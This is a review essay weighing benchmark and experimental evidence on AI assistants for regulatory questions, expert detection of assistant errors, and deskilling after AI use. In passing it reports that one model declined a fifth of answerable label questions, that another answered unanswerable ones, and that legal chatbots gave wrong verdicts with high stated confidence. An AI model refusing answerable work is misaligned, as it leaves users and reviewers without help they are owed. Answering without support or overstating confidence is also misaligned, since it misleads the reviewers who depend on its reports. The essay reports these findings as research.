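A test in financial services shows how misleading an automatic grade can be. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used the rulebooks of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre. They graded answers with an existing measure that has three parts. *E* is how well the retrieved passages support the answer, *C* is how far they contradict it, and *O* is the share of the obligations in the passages that the answer covers:

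score = (*E* − *C* + *O* + 1) / 3

The same models then answered from memory, without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell only from 0.668 to 0.657. The answers from memory sounded plausible but misstated obligations, left out conditions and cited nothing. They covered fewer obligations (17% instead of 30%), which lowered the score. But they were also vague, so the passages contradicted them less, and *C* fell from 0.189 to 0.081, which nearly offset the lower coverage.

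These were small models that a bank can run on its own computers, so the scores mean little for a drug company with access to a larger one. The flaw in the grading would still matter to a drug company, because it could replace a careful assistant with a vague one and see almost no change in the score. Coverage of obligations comes closest to counting omission errors, and a single overall score hides it.

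The retrieval results of Deußer and colleagues don't depend on this measure. After they trained the search on regulatory questions and added a keyword search, the right passage appeared among the first ten results in 77% of cases, up from 26%. An ordinary keyword search alone reached 68%, probably because rulebooks repeat defined terms exactly.

Questions from real work seem to be harder than generated ones. The research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the German arm of the accounting firm PwC tested an assistant that PwC's risk and quality department uses. Hillebrand, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Risk and Quality Assurance*, report a best score of 3.79 out of 5, with GPT-4o, on 124 real queries for which 13 experts had prepared answers. Changing the passage size or the type of search changed the score by at most 0.2, while replacing GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered it to 3.27.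 Agarwal and colleagues' test, with a score of 4.73, used a different scale, so the gap between the two scores only suggests that real questions are harder.

GPT-4o also graded the answers and was told to penalise missing details only slightly. Its grades correlated at 0.70 with the experts' grades, so they explained about half of the variation in them. That is good enough for choosing between two versions of a system, but it is weak evidence that any particular answer is safe to use, because a small missing detail can change the conclusion for an auditor or a drug company.

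### Results with newer models

The best recent evidence on regulatory questions concerns the EU AI Act rather than drug law. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes a contest with 110 questions, most written by experts. Each question had a list of up to five points that an answer had to contain, and GPT-5.4 checked the answers against the list. Five developers entered purpose-built assistants, which the organisers compared with general-purpose systems, including GPT-5.5 with a basic retrieval step that supplied five excerpts. In a harder version, the question followed a long conversation, and after the first answer a simulated user said it might be wrong and asked again.

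| System | All points correct | All points correct, harder version | Expected provisions cited | Professional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90% | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 with basic retrieval | 89% | 89% | 91% | 100% |
| Pharos Labs | 89% | 86% | 94% | 100% |
| Lowest-scoring entrant | 63% | 62% | 66% | 97% |

Virgolin and colleagues say that two entrants, Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI, outperformed the general-purpose systems. The two did so on the overall score, which also includes brevity, citation precision and speed, but on correctness alone GPT-5.5 with basic retrieval was as good as either. The lowest-scoring entrant sounded almost as professional as the best, so a reviewer can't judge these systems by their tone.

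This grading detects omissions better than the other methods, since an answer fails if it lacks a required point. One question was about a contractor that adapts an AI system for a region's gas supply. In 39 of 48 gradings, the answer failed on at least one required point, for instance by leaving out the obligations of those who use such a system. The method is weaker at detecting false statements, because it does not penalize those unrelated to the listed points.

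The best systems got about 95% of individual points right but only about 90% of whole answers, because an answer fails if it misses one point. If each point has probability *p* of being right and the points are independent, an answer with *n* points is fully correct with probability *pⁿ*. The questions had 2.6 points on average, and 0.954 to the power of 2.6 is 0.88, close to the actual result. At the same rate, a system would answer a filing question with six points fully correctly about 75% of the time. Real points aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that accuracy measured on simple questions will overstate accuracy on complicated ones.

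An error rate of 10% is also well above the level at which review would do more harm than good. By the earlier arithmetic, a reviewer who introduces errors into 1% of the right answers needs to catch just over 9% of the wrong ones to remove more errors than they add. The true error rate may be lower than 10%, because some of the required points were debatable. On the two questions that systems failed most often, the organisers required a plain "no" and rejected "not necessarily". A regulatory consultancy both organised and funded the contest.

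Tests on drug documents give less encouraging results. For *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with FDA staff who assess generic drugs and used a language model to write 17,223 questions about 700 drug labels. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus. With the whole label, the models correctly answered an average of 53% of the simple factual questions and 40% of the questions that required information from two sections. With only the relevant passages, they answered about 80% of the factual questions correctly. Longer labels led to more errors. Giving a model the whole document therefore doesn't guarantee that it will use the right part.

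The grading in this test was probably too harsh. In a sample of 19 factual answers, the grading model passed only two thirds of those that people judged correct. The questions are also about what a drug label says, such as how food affects absorption, not about what the law requires of a company.

The results on refusals matter to any firm that wants people to check only the answers the assistant is unsure of. GPT-5.2 declined to answer 21% of the factual questions even though the label contained the answer, which would create much unnecessary work for reviewers. Claude Opus declined only 11%, but when the label did not contain the answer, it gave one anyway 23% of the time, and those answers would have reached the user unchecked.

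*Sino-US-DrugQA*, a benchmark on Chinese and American drug regulation, is closer to the questions that companies ask. The four models tested scored between 83% and 86%. All of them did worse when a question compared the two countries, as companies that sell in both often have to do.

### The missing comparison with experts

None of these tests had a regulatory expert answer the same questions under the same conditions as the assistant. Experts wrote questions, prepared reference answers or graded responses. Where an expert's answer is the standard, it counts as correct by definition. A score of 90% on such a test therefore doesn't show whether the assistant is better or worse than the experts it would replace. If experts working at normal speed would match the reference answers only 85% of the time, for example, the assistant would be better.

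They might well fall short of it. When the three clinicians in FDA's test graded answers separately, their agreement had a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. People who disagree that much about whether an answer is good would presumably also write different answers.

The tests also leave out some of the hardest parts of the job. When a question is written from a passage, the passage contains the answer and the question normally includes the facts needed to find it. The firm that asks about its coating move may not mention the thicker coat, and a good expert would ask. Tests that use only questions with known answers also exclude those on which the guidances conflict or give no answer.

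A fair comparison between experts and an assistant would use new questions from a company's or regulator's actual work. Both would answer the same questions, the experts with their usual sources and time limits, and other experts would grade the answers without knowing where each came from. The graders would score omissions separately and weight errors by the harm they could do. Another group of experts should answer with the assistant's help, since a firm that keeps its experts would probably give them the tool.

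The comparison would also need more questions than most of these tests had. If an assistant answers *n* questions without error, one can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 2%, the level at which review did harm in the earlier example, the assistant would have to answer about 150 questions without error. An assistant that is 99% accurate would do this only about one time in five, so a firm would usually need several hundred questions. It would also need a new set whenever the rules or the model changed.

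## Experiments on whether experts notice wrong answers

To measure how often reviewers notice wrong answers, researchers have to show them answers already known to be right or wrong. This is easiest in medicine, where exam questions and solved cases have agreed answers, so most of the experiments below tested physicians. None tested regulatory staff. The experiment closest to regulatory work used an assistant that retrieves and cites passages.

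### The CORA study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a dermatology assistant called CORA. It searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, and a model checks whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, CORA rewords the search and tries again, for up to three rounds. The ten best passages go to a language model, Llama-4 Scout, which picks an answer and lists the passages it used. The team chose this model because a clinic could run it on its own computers, though a stronger commercial model would probably make fewer errors.

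The participants were 46 physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. Every question had three steps.

1. The physician chose an answer alone.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support the answer.
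3. The physician kept the first answer or changed it.

The instructions ruled out consulting books or colleagues, and the invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 physicians improving and one getting worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The published counts are detailed enough to work out how often CORA was right in the same decisions, and what happened for each combination of physician and CORA being right or wrong.

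| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 | 128 |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of these (34%). This is the study's closest figure to a detection rate, but it may be slightly too low because some physicians could have rejected CORA's wrong answer and chosen another wrong one.

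In all 31 cases the physician had already chosen the right answer before seeing CORA's. When both were wrong at first, no physician found the right answer by reading the citations. The detection rate in this study is therefore the product of two shares:

*d* = *k* × *r*

*k* is the share of the assistant's wrong answers that the reviewer would have got right alone, and *r* is the share of those for which she keeps her own answer. In the study, *k* was 48/92, or 52%, and *r* was 31/48, or 65%.

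In this simple account, deskilling lowers *k* and automation bias lowers *r*. If the physicians' knowledge had faded until *k* was 40%, they would have caught 26% of the errors instead of 34%, even if they were just as willing to disagree with CORA.

The value of *k* was also lower than the physicians' general competence would suggest. Working alone, they were right on 73% of the questions CORA answered correctly but only 52% of those it got wrong, presumably because the same questions are hard for both. A company that assumes its experts will catch most errors because they know the subject well would overestimate *k* for the same reason. However, a regulatory reviewer can raise *k* by looking things up.

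### How far physicians followed right and wrong advice

Chanda and colleagues describe the physicians' behaviour with two measures from earlier work on reliance. These measures leave out decisions in which the physician and the assistant were initially both right or both wrong.

When the person was wrong at first and the assistant was right, the person switched to the assistant's answer in 110 of 171 decisions (64.3%). This share is called relative AI reliance.

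Relative self-reliance (*r* above) is how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the assistant was wrong. Here they did so in 31 of 48 decisions, or 64.6%.

Ideally, AI reliance and self-reliance would both be 100%. Someone who always followed the assistant would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who ignored it would do the reverse. The physicians did neither, so Chanda and colleagues conclude that they did not simply defer to CORA. However, the physicians' scores differed greatly depending on whether an answer's citations looked convincing, which the averages do not show.

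| | No citation seemed to support the answer | At least one citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice (relative AI reliance) | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Resisted wrong advice (relative self-reliance) | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians who had initially been right gave up their answer in 8% of cases if no citation seemed to support CORA's advice, and in 65% if one did. They accepted correct advice with a seemingly supportive citation in 77% of cases, so they could barely distinguish good advice from bad when a citation seemed to support it.

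The physicians had to rate every cited passage before they could continue, yet they still judged some passages to support answers that were wrong. Chanda and colleagues suggest that these passages were on the right topic, such as the right disease or drug, but didn't establish the answer. A regulatory assistant that correctly quotes the CBE-30 default for a delayed-release tablet is also citing a passage that is on topic but doesn't establish the answer. Telling reviewers to open every citation might even make such errors more convincing.

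The physicians lost more right answers by trusting CORA too little than by trusting it too much. In 219 decisions, either CORA or the physician was right at first, but not both, and CORA was right in 171 of these. The physicians ended with 141 right answers, but would have had 171 if they had always switched to CORA's answer. Even when no citation seemed supportive, always switching would have given 50 right answers out of 75 instead of 40.

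This is hindsight, because the physicians did not know how accurate CORA was. The count also weights all errors equally, although for a regulatory reviewer, wrongly conceding that prior approval is not needed is usually worse than wrongly insisting that it is.

### What the CORA results leave open

The effect of citations is less certain than the size of the difference suggests. The two groups that received wrong advice contained only 23 and 25 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% figure runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have rated its citations as more supportive because they already agreed with the answer.

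There is some independent evidence that citations influence people. Chanda and colleagues mention an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which citations raised people's trust in generated answers even when the citations were random. But the participants were not experts, and the experiment measured only the trust they reported. A better test would pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove the point, only match the topic or contradict the point, and would include answers with no passage. For regulatory staff, one item could be the answer "CBE-30" for the delayed-release tablet, shown to half of them with the default quoted and to the other half without it.

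The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA and no group that used ordinary reference works, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

The study is an uncertain guide to regulatory work for several reasons. A multiple-choice question always shows the right answer, whereas nothing on a reviewer's screen mentions the thicker coat, so the study can test commission errors but not omission errors. The physicians also had to choose an answer before they saw CORA's. A reviewer who starts by reading the assistant's draft has no answer of her own to defend, so she may catch fewer errors than they did. The names of the guidelines and textbook were hidden from the physicians, while a regulatory assistant normally shows that a passage comes from the federal code or an FDA guidance, which could give the passage more authority. However, the physicians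 expected to finish in under half an hour and could not ask a colleague, which may have made them catch fewer errors than reviewers would.

Chanda and colleagues took their questions from the 45% that had passed CORA's own check for sufficient evidence. A firm that escalated only answers that failed such a check would therefore have sent all 92 wrong ones to users without review.

### The expert, the assistant and the two together

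CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians were right in 82.6% after considering its answers, so they would have done better by copying them. The results for the 192 questions that three physicians each rated also give 87.5% for CORA. Using the earlier formula for errors after review, the physicians caught 34% of the wrong answers but turned 10% of the right ones into wrong ones, so errors rose from 92 to 128. In most cases where a right answer became a wrong one, the physician had kept their own wrong answer after seeing CORA's right one.

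Three randomised trials make a similar comparison with more realistic tasks. The oldest, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave 50 American physicians an hour to work on up to six case descriptions. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from.

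Goh's group then ran a larger trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), in which 92 physicians made decisions about tests and treatment. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) returned to the diagnostic cases with 70 clinicians and a version of GPT-4 that had detailed instructions for working with them. One group read the model's analysis before writing their own, and the other read it afterwards. The system could then compare the two analyses and criticise both.

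| Trial | Expert alone | Expert with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tests and treatment | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis, assistant second | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis, assistant first | 75% | 85% | 87% |

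Experts using the assistant did not score higher than the assistant alone in any of these trials. The gap was large only in the oldest trial, where access to GPT-4 barely helped the physicians. In the two later trials, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Those trials compared the physicians' answers with only 25 and 30 answers from the assistant alone. In the trial on tests and treatment, the true difference could plausibly range from 9 points in favour of the assistant alone to 7 points in favour of the physicians using it.

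The last column's label, "Assistant alone", is slightly misleading because in the 2024 trial the researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the physicians wrote their own. Everett and colleagues built the instructions into their system, and the clinicians who used it gained much more than the 2024 physicians did. Everett and colleagues credit the system's design, but their participants were also more used to such tools, which may explain part of the gain.

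The grading also favoured the model somewhat. In the trial on tests and treatment, answers earned points for correct content and lost none for incorrect content, which rewarded listing everything plausible. A company that follows an incorrect recommendation can't ignore the error as the grading did. Using the assistant didn't always save time either. In the same trial, physicians with GPT-4 took around 13 minutes per case, about two minutes longer than those without it.

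Everett and colleagues also found that the assistant's second opinion was often not independent of the clinician's. In a sample of cases, the model's list of possible diagnoses contained all three of the clinician's first ideas 48% of the time when it had seen them, despite instructions to disregard them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A regulatory reviewer who writes "I think this is a CBE-30, is that right?" may likewise get agreement that is only weak evidence she is right.

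### Averages over many experiments

The same pattern appears well outside medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, most of them with older kinds of AI than language models. To compare different tasks they used a standardised difference, Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation

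People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). These effect sizes include a correction for small samples.

The combination beat both the people and the AI when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The experiment with birds and hotel reviews that Appiah describes is one of the 106. On the birds, people scored 81%, the program 73% and the two together 90%. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the program 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the program.

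The same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experiments test the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so some of the entries are probably wrong. But the result agrees with the earlier one, which did not use AI agents.

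Both negative averages probably exaggerate the loss a little, because taking the better of two measured scores tends to select one that is too high by chance. Results also vary widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what would happen in a particular department.

### What this means for employing fewer reviewers

These experiments support part of the case for replacing experts. Several of the trials suggest that when an assistant is clearly more accurate than the experts, having them approve or change each answer lowers average accuracy.

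Whether this applies to regulatory questions depends on how the assistant and experts compare on the same questions, which the accuracy tests did not measure. If experts are still better at identifying which filing a site change needs, the results of Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the two together would do better than either alone. Experts may be better only on difficult questions, and this will change as models improve. The three randomised trials all used GPT-4. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary of a study in *Science*, reports that OpenAI's later model o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases.

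But the trials gave the assistant a head start that a regulatory department would not give it, because a person had already examined the patient and written down the relevant findings. For the coating move, someone at the company has to do the equivalent by describing the change, including the thicker coat. "Assistant alone" in these trials means that nobody reviewed the answer, although someone with expertise had already supplied the findings.

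An average can also hide the effect of an assistant's consistent fault. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this. A regulatory assistant that always interprets the 1995 filing categories by their present meaning would have such a fault. The expert is better than the assistant on those questions, even if the assistant is better overall.

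Experts can also fail by ignoring good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure, but seeing its results did not make them more accurate on average, because they gave the results too little weight. When the AI was uncertain, its results made them less accurate. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes letting the AI handle the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians.

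That would replace experts for part of the work, and it needs a trustworthy measure of confidence. *AutoAnalysis* offers some support for dividing the work in advance, since combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, because experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

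### Time pressure

Staffing cuts would probably put experts under more time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such pressure on 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images, this time with the predictions of an AI that detects cells. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

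For part of the analysis, an estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a genetic test. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right in the first round followed a wrong prediction and became wrong. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong followed a right prediction and became right. On this measure, the AI's predictions caused slightly more errors than they corrected, but the average distance from the true percentage fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

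These reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates each. But the wrong estimates were off by 27.8 points on average with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. The experts also moved further towards the AI's prediction under time pressure. In a statistical model of the final estimate, the weight on the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with the countdown, while the weight on the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

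With so few reversals, the study could easily have missed an increase of three or four percentage points. The AI may also not have caused all of the reversals, since people often give different figures when they judge the same image twice, and no group repeated the task without help. The 7% is not directly comparable with the CORA results. It is a share of all aided estimates, so it depends on how often the AI is wrong, and this AI made substantial errors on about half of the images. The equivalent figure for CORA is 17 of 736, or 2%.

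The task was visual and the AI used no language, so this study is further from regulatory work than the CORA study. A ten-second countdown also differs from a queue of 80 answers, and Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that it differs from real pathology work too. The distinction between how often people are misled and how badly could still matter. If a change needed prior approval, a firm that only reports it in the annual report has made a worse error than one that filed a CBE-30. A department that only counts errors would not notice if hurried reviewers began to make more of the worse ones.

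In this study, experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI, and those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it slightly less. This is some evidence for keeping experienced reviewers, but it doesn't show that they were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, because relying less on the AI also means ignoring more of its good advice.

### Evidence from legal work

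Lawyers' work resembles regulatory work more closely than physicians' work does, because lawyers also check whether a cited text supports a conclusion. Research on AI in legal work mostly does not measure how many wrong answers lawyers catch. A survey of the field, *From Process to Evidence* (2026), discusses four kinds of study, none of which measures this: studies of material invented by general models, errors in commercial research tools, law professors' preferences between AI answers and those of colleagues, and software that checks citations.

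In the citation-checking study, researchers inserted errors into legal briefs and asked AI systems to detect them. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The systems reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but were unreliable at finding wrong page references and real cases whose content the brief misrepresented.

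People seem to have the same difficulty. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study with American public defenders, one lawyer described commercial tools that give a reasonable-sounding account of the law and cite a real case that doesn't support it. This lawyer had read the case. Others said misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors.

Even errors that are easy to detect get through when nobody checks. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes a senior barrister who apologised to the Supreme Court of Victoria for citing non-existent judgments in a murder case, and another filing with nearly thirty defective citations. Anyone could have found that the judgments didn't exist by searching for them. Like the accountants at AccComp, these lawyers were responsible for what they filed but didn't check it. Such cases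 can't be used to estimate a detection rate because courts never see the errors that lawyers catch before filing.

An assistant's stated confidence is a poor guide to which answers need checking. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, asked chatbots about Indian contract law and counted wrong verdicts given with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. Meta AI often applied rules from before an amendment while giving an average confidence of 9.1. A regulatory reviewer who checked only the answers with low stated confidence could miss those that rely on superseded guidance.

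## Experiments on what people can do after the assistant is taken away

The physicians who tested CORA caught its errors only when they already knew the right answer, and most had presumably learned it without an assistant. A regulatory associate who starts work today may have to learn while an assistant answers most of her questions. Several research teams have studied this situation by letting people practise with an assistant and then testing them without it. Most participants were students, programmers or adults recruited online, and none worked in regulatory affairs.

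### Two quantities that are easy to confuse

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, defines two measures for people who check claims with an AI tool. The epistemic transfer effect compares how well people do later, without the tool, after different kinds of practice:

transfer effect = later unaided score after practice with the tool − later unaided score after a comparison activity

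The comparison group can do the same work without the tool, or something unrelated. Both groups answer new questions after a delay, for example one or two weeks.

The tool-removal cost compares how well people do now with the tool and without it, after the same practice:

removal cost = score with the tool now − score without it now

Trattner illustrates the difference with invented figures that fit a regulatory department equally well. Suppose three groups of new associates each spend a few weeks in a different way, then answer unfamiliar questions about site changes on their own.

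| Earlier practice | Later score without the assistant |
|---|---|
| Site-change questions with the assistant | 70% |
| Site-change questions without it | 70% |
| Unrelated work | 60% |

If the first group scores 90% with the assistant, its score drops 20 points when the assistant is removed. The group still does as well as the associates who practiced without the assistant, so the drop doesn't show that the assistant harmed the group's skills. The transfer effect is zero compared with unaided practice and +10 points compared with no practice. If the company then buys a better model that raises the group's assisted score to 96%, the drop grows to 26 points, although nobody has forgotten anything.

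The reverse can happen too. If the first group scored 62% with a poor assistant and 60% alone, removing the assistant would lower their score by only 2 points, but they would still score 10 points lower than the associates who practised unaided.

A negative transfer effect doesn't prove deskilling, because both groups may have improved, with the group that used the assistant improving less. To show that people lost a skill, researchers also need participants' earlier scores on equally difficult questions. The result depends on what participants may use during the test. A test that lets associates consult the 2004 guidance but not the assistant is closer to their job than a test of memory.

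These conditions are hard to meet, as Trattner's own data show. In a study of 552 American adults who judged health claims, accuracy fell from 89% with AI to 69% without it in one group and from 92% to 64% in another. But the questions with AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the difference.

### Fractions and reading passages

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The model already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the solution. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on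 their answers.

The second experiment repeated the first with improvements, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. The table gives results for the final three problems, which everyone attempted without help. Effect sizes are Cohen's *d*, a standardised difference like Hedges' *g*.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved (assistant earlier) | Solved (never had it) | *d* | Skipped (assistant earlier) | Skipped (never had it) |
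|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. This removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the assistant group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members. If the 43 excluded controls had solved a tenth of the final problems, including them would have lowered the control group's average to about 57% and almost eliminated the gap.

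In the second experiment, everyone took a short pretest alone, and exclusions were based on that pretest. The control group also had a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared at the same point as the assistant. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. This estimate is the most trustworthy of the three because it has the largest sample and the fairest comparison.

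In each experiment, the difference between the groups in skipping was about half the difference in problems solved, so up to half of the gap in problems solved may come from people giving up. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because adults are unlikely to forget fractions after ten minutes with an assistant. The control group had just done a dozen problems themselves and were in practice, while some people in the assistant group may have resented losing their help. A regulatory associate can't skip a filing, but she can do something similar by accepting the assistant's answer without opening the guidance.

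Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who wanted hints or clarifications solved 76%, close to the control group's 77%. People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so this comparison doesn't show that hints are harmless. Those who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, probably because they were better at fractions to begin with, although the groups' scores on the three easy pretest problems did not differ significantly.

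### Programmers learning something new

Most adults have learned fractions before, so those two experiments provide little evidence about whether people using AI fail to learn a new skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this more directly with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks and could use instructions and web search. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

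The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (*d* = 0.74) and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs to check an assistant's work. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because it made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median number of errors was three in the control group and one in the group with the assistant.

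More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, although Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study, describes them as mostly junior. The control group scored higher on average at every level of experience. Experienced people become novices again when their subject changes. If FDA rewrites the SUPAC series, experts who ask an assistant to look up the new categories every time may never learn them.

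Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant into six patterns of use.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
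| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny, and nobody was assigned to them at random. People who already understood the subject better may have asked better questions. It would be worth testing the pattern in the table by randomly telling some people to ask for explanations and others to ask only for answers.

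In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter did so in the second, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. A company that wants to know how its associates perform without AI will probably have to supervise the test.

### A tutor that withholds answers

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomised the kind of help pupils had when practising maths. The study involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school, over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface. Another used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead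 of answers. The control group had textbooks and notes.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that, during practice, the pupils with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group and those with GPT Tutor did 127% better. In a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group. These differences are relative, so if the control group had averaged 50 points out of 100, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 41.5.

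This experiment is the best evidence that harm to learning depends on how an assistant is built, because the pupils didn't choose which version they got. The tutor also had the teachers' input, so the experiment doesn't prove that withholding answers helped. Pupils who used the tutor did far better during practice, but they had no measurable advantage on the exam over pupils who used a textbook.

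Letting learners choose when to get help may not be enough to protect their learning. Another team that included Hamsa Bastani compared chess students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked with students whose system decided when to help. The students with free access asked for help about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by week 12, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. They learned less, and tests weeks after the training still found a difference, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*. In interviews, students said they had known that too much help would hurt their learning. Both articles come from business schools describing their own faculty's work. The study is still valuable because it tested students weeks later, while most of the others tested people immediately.

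### Making help cheaper

In August 2026, Wu, Belem and colleagues reported an experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. Participants solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order according to five rules. They did some puzzles alone, spent 20 minutes on puzzles with or without help, and then did more alone. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points, with the amount assigned at random. A solved puzzle earned one point. The "AI" was simulated and always right. After exclusions, 124 people remained.

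| Group | Average requests for help | Gain in correct placements per minute, first phase to last | Time per puzzle in the last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help available | none | 1.95 | 92 s |
| Help at 0.18 points | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 s |
| Help at 0.1 points | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 s |

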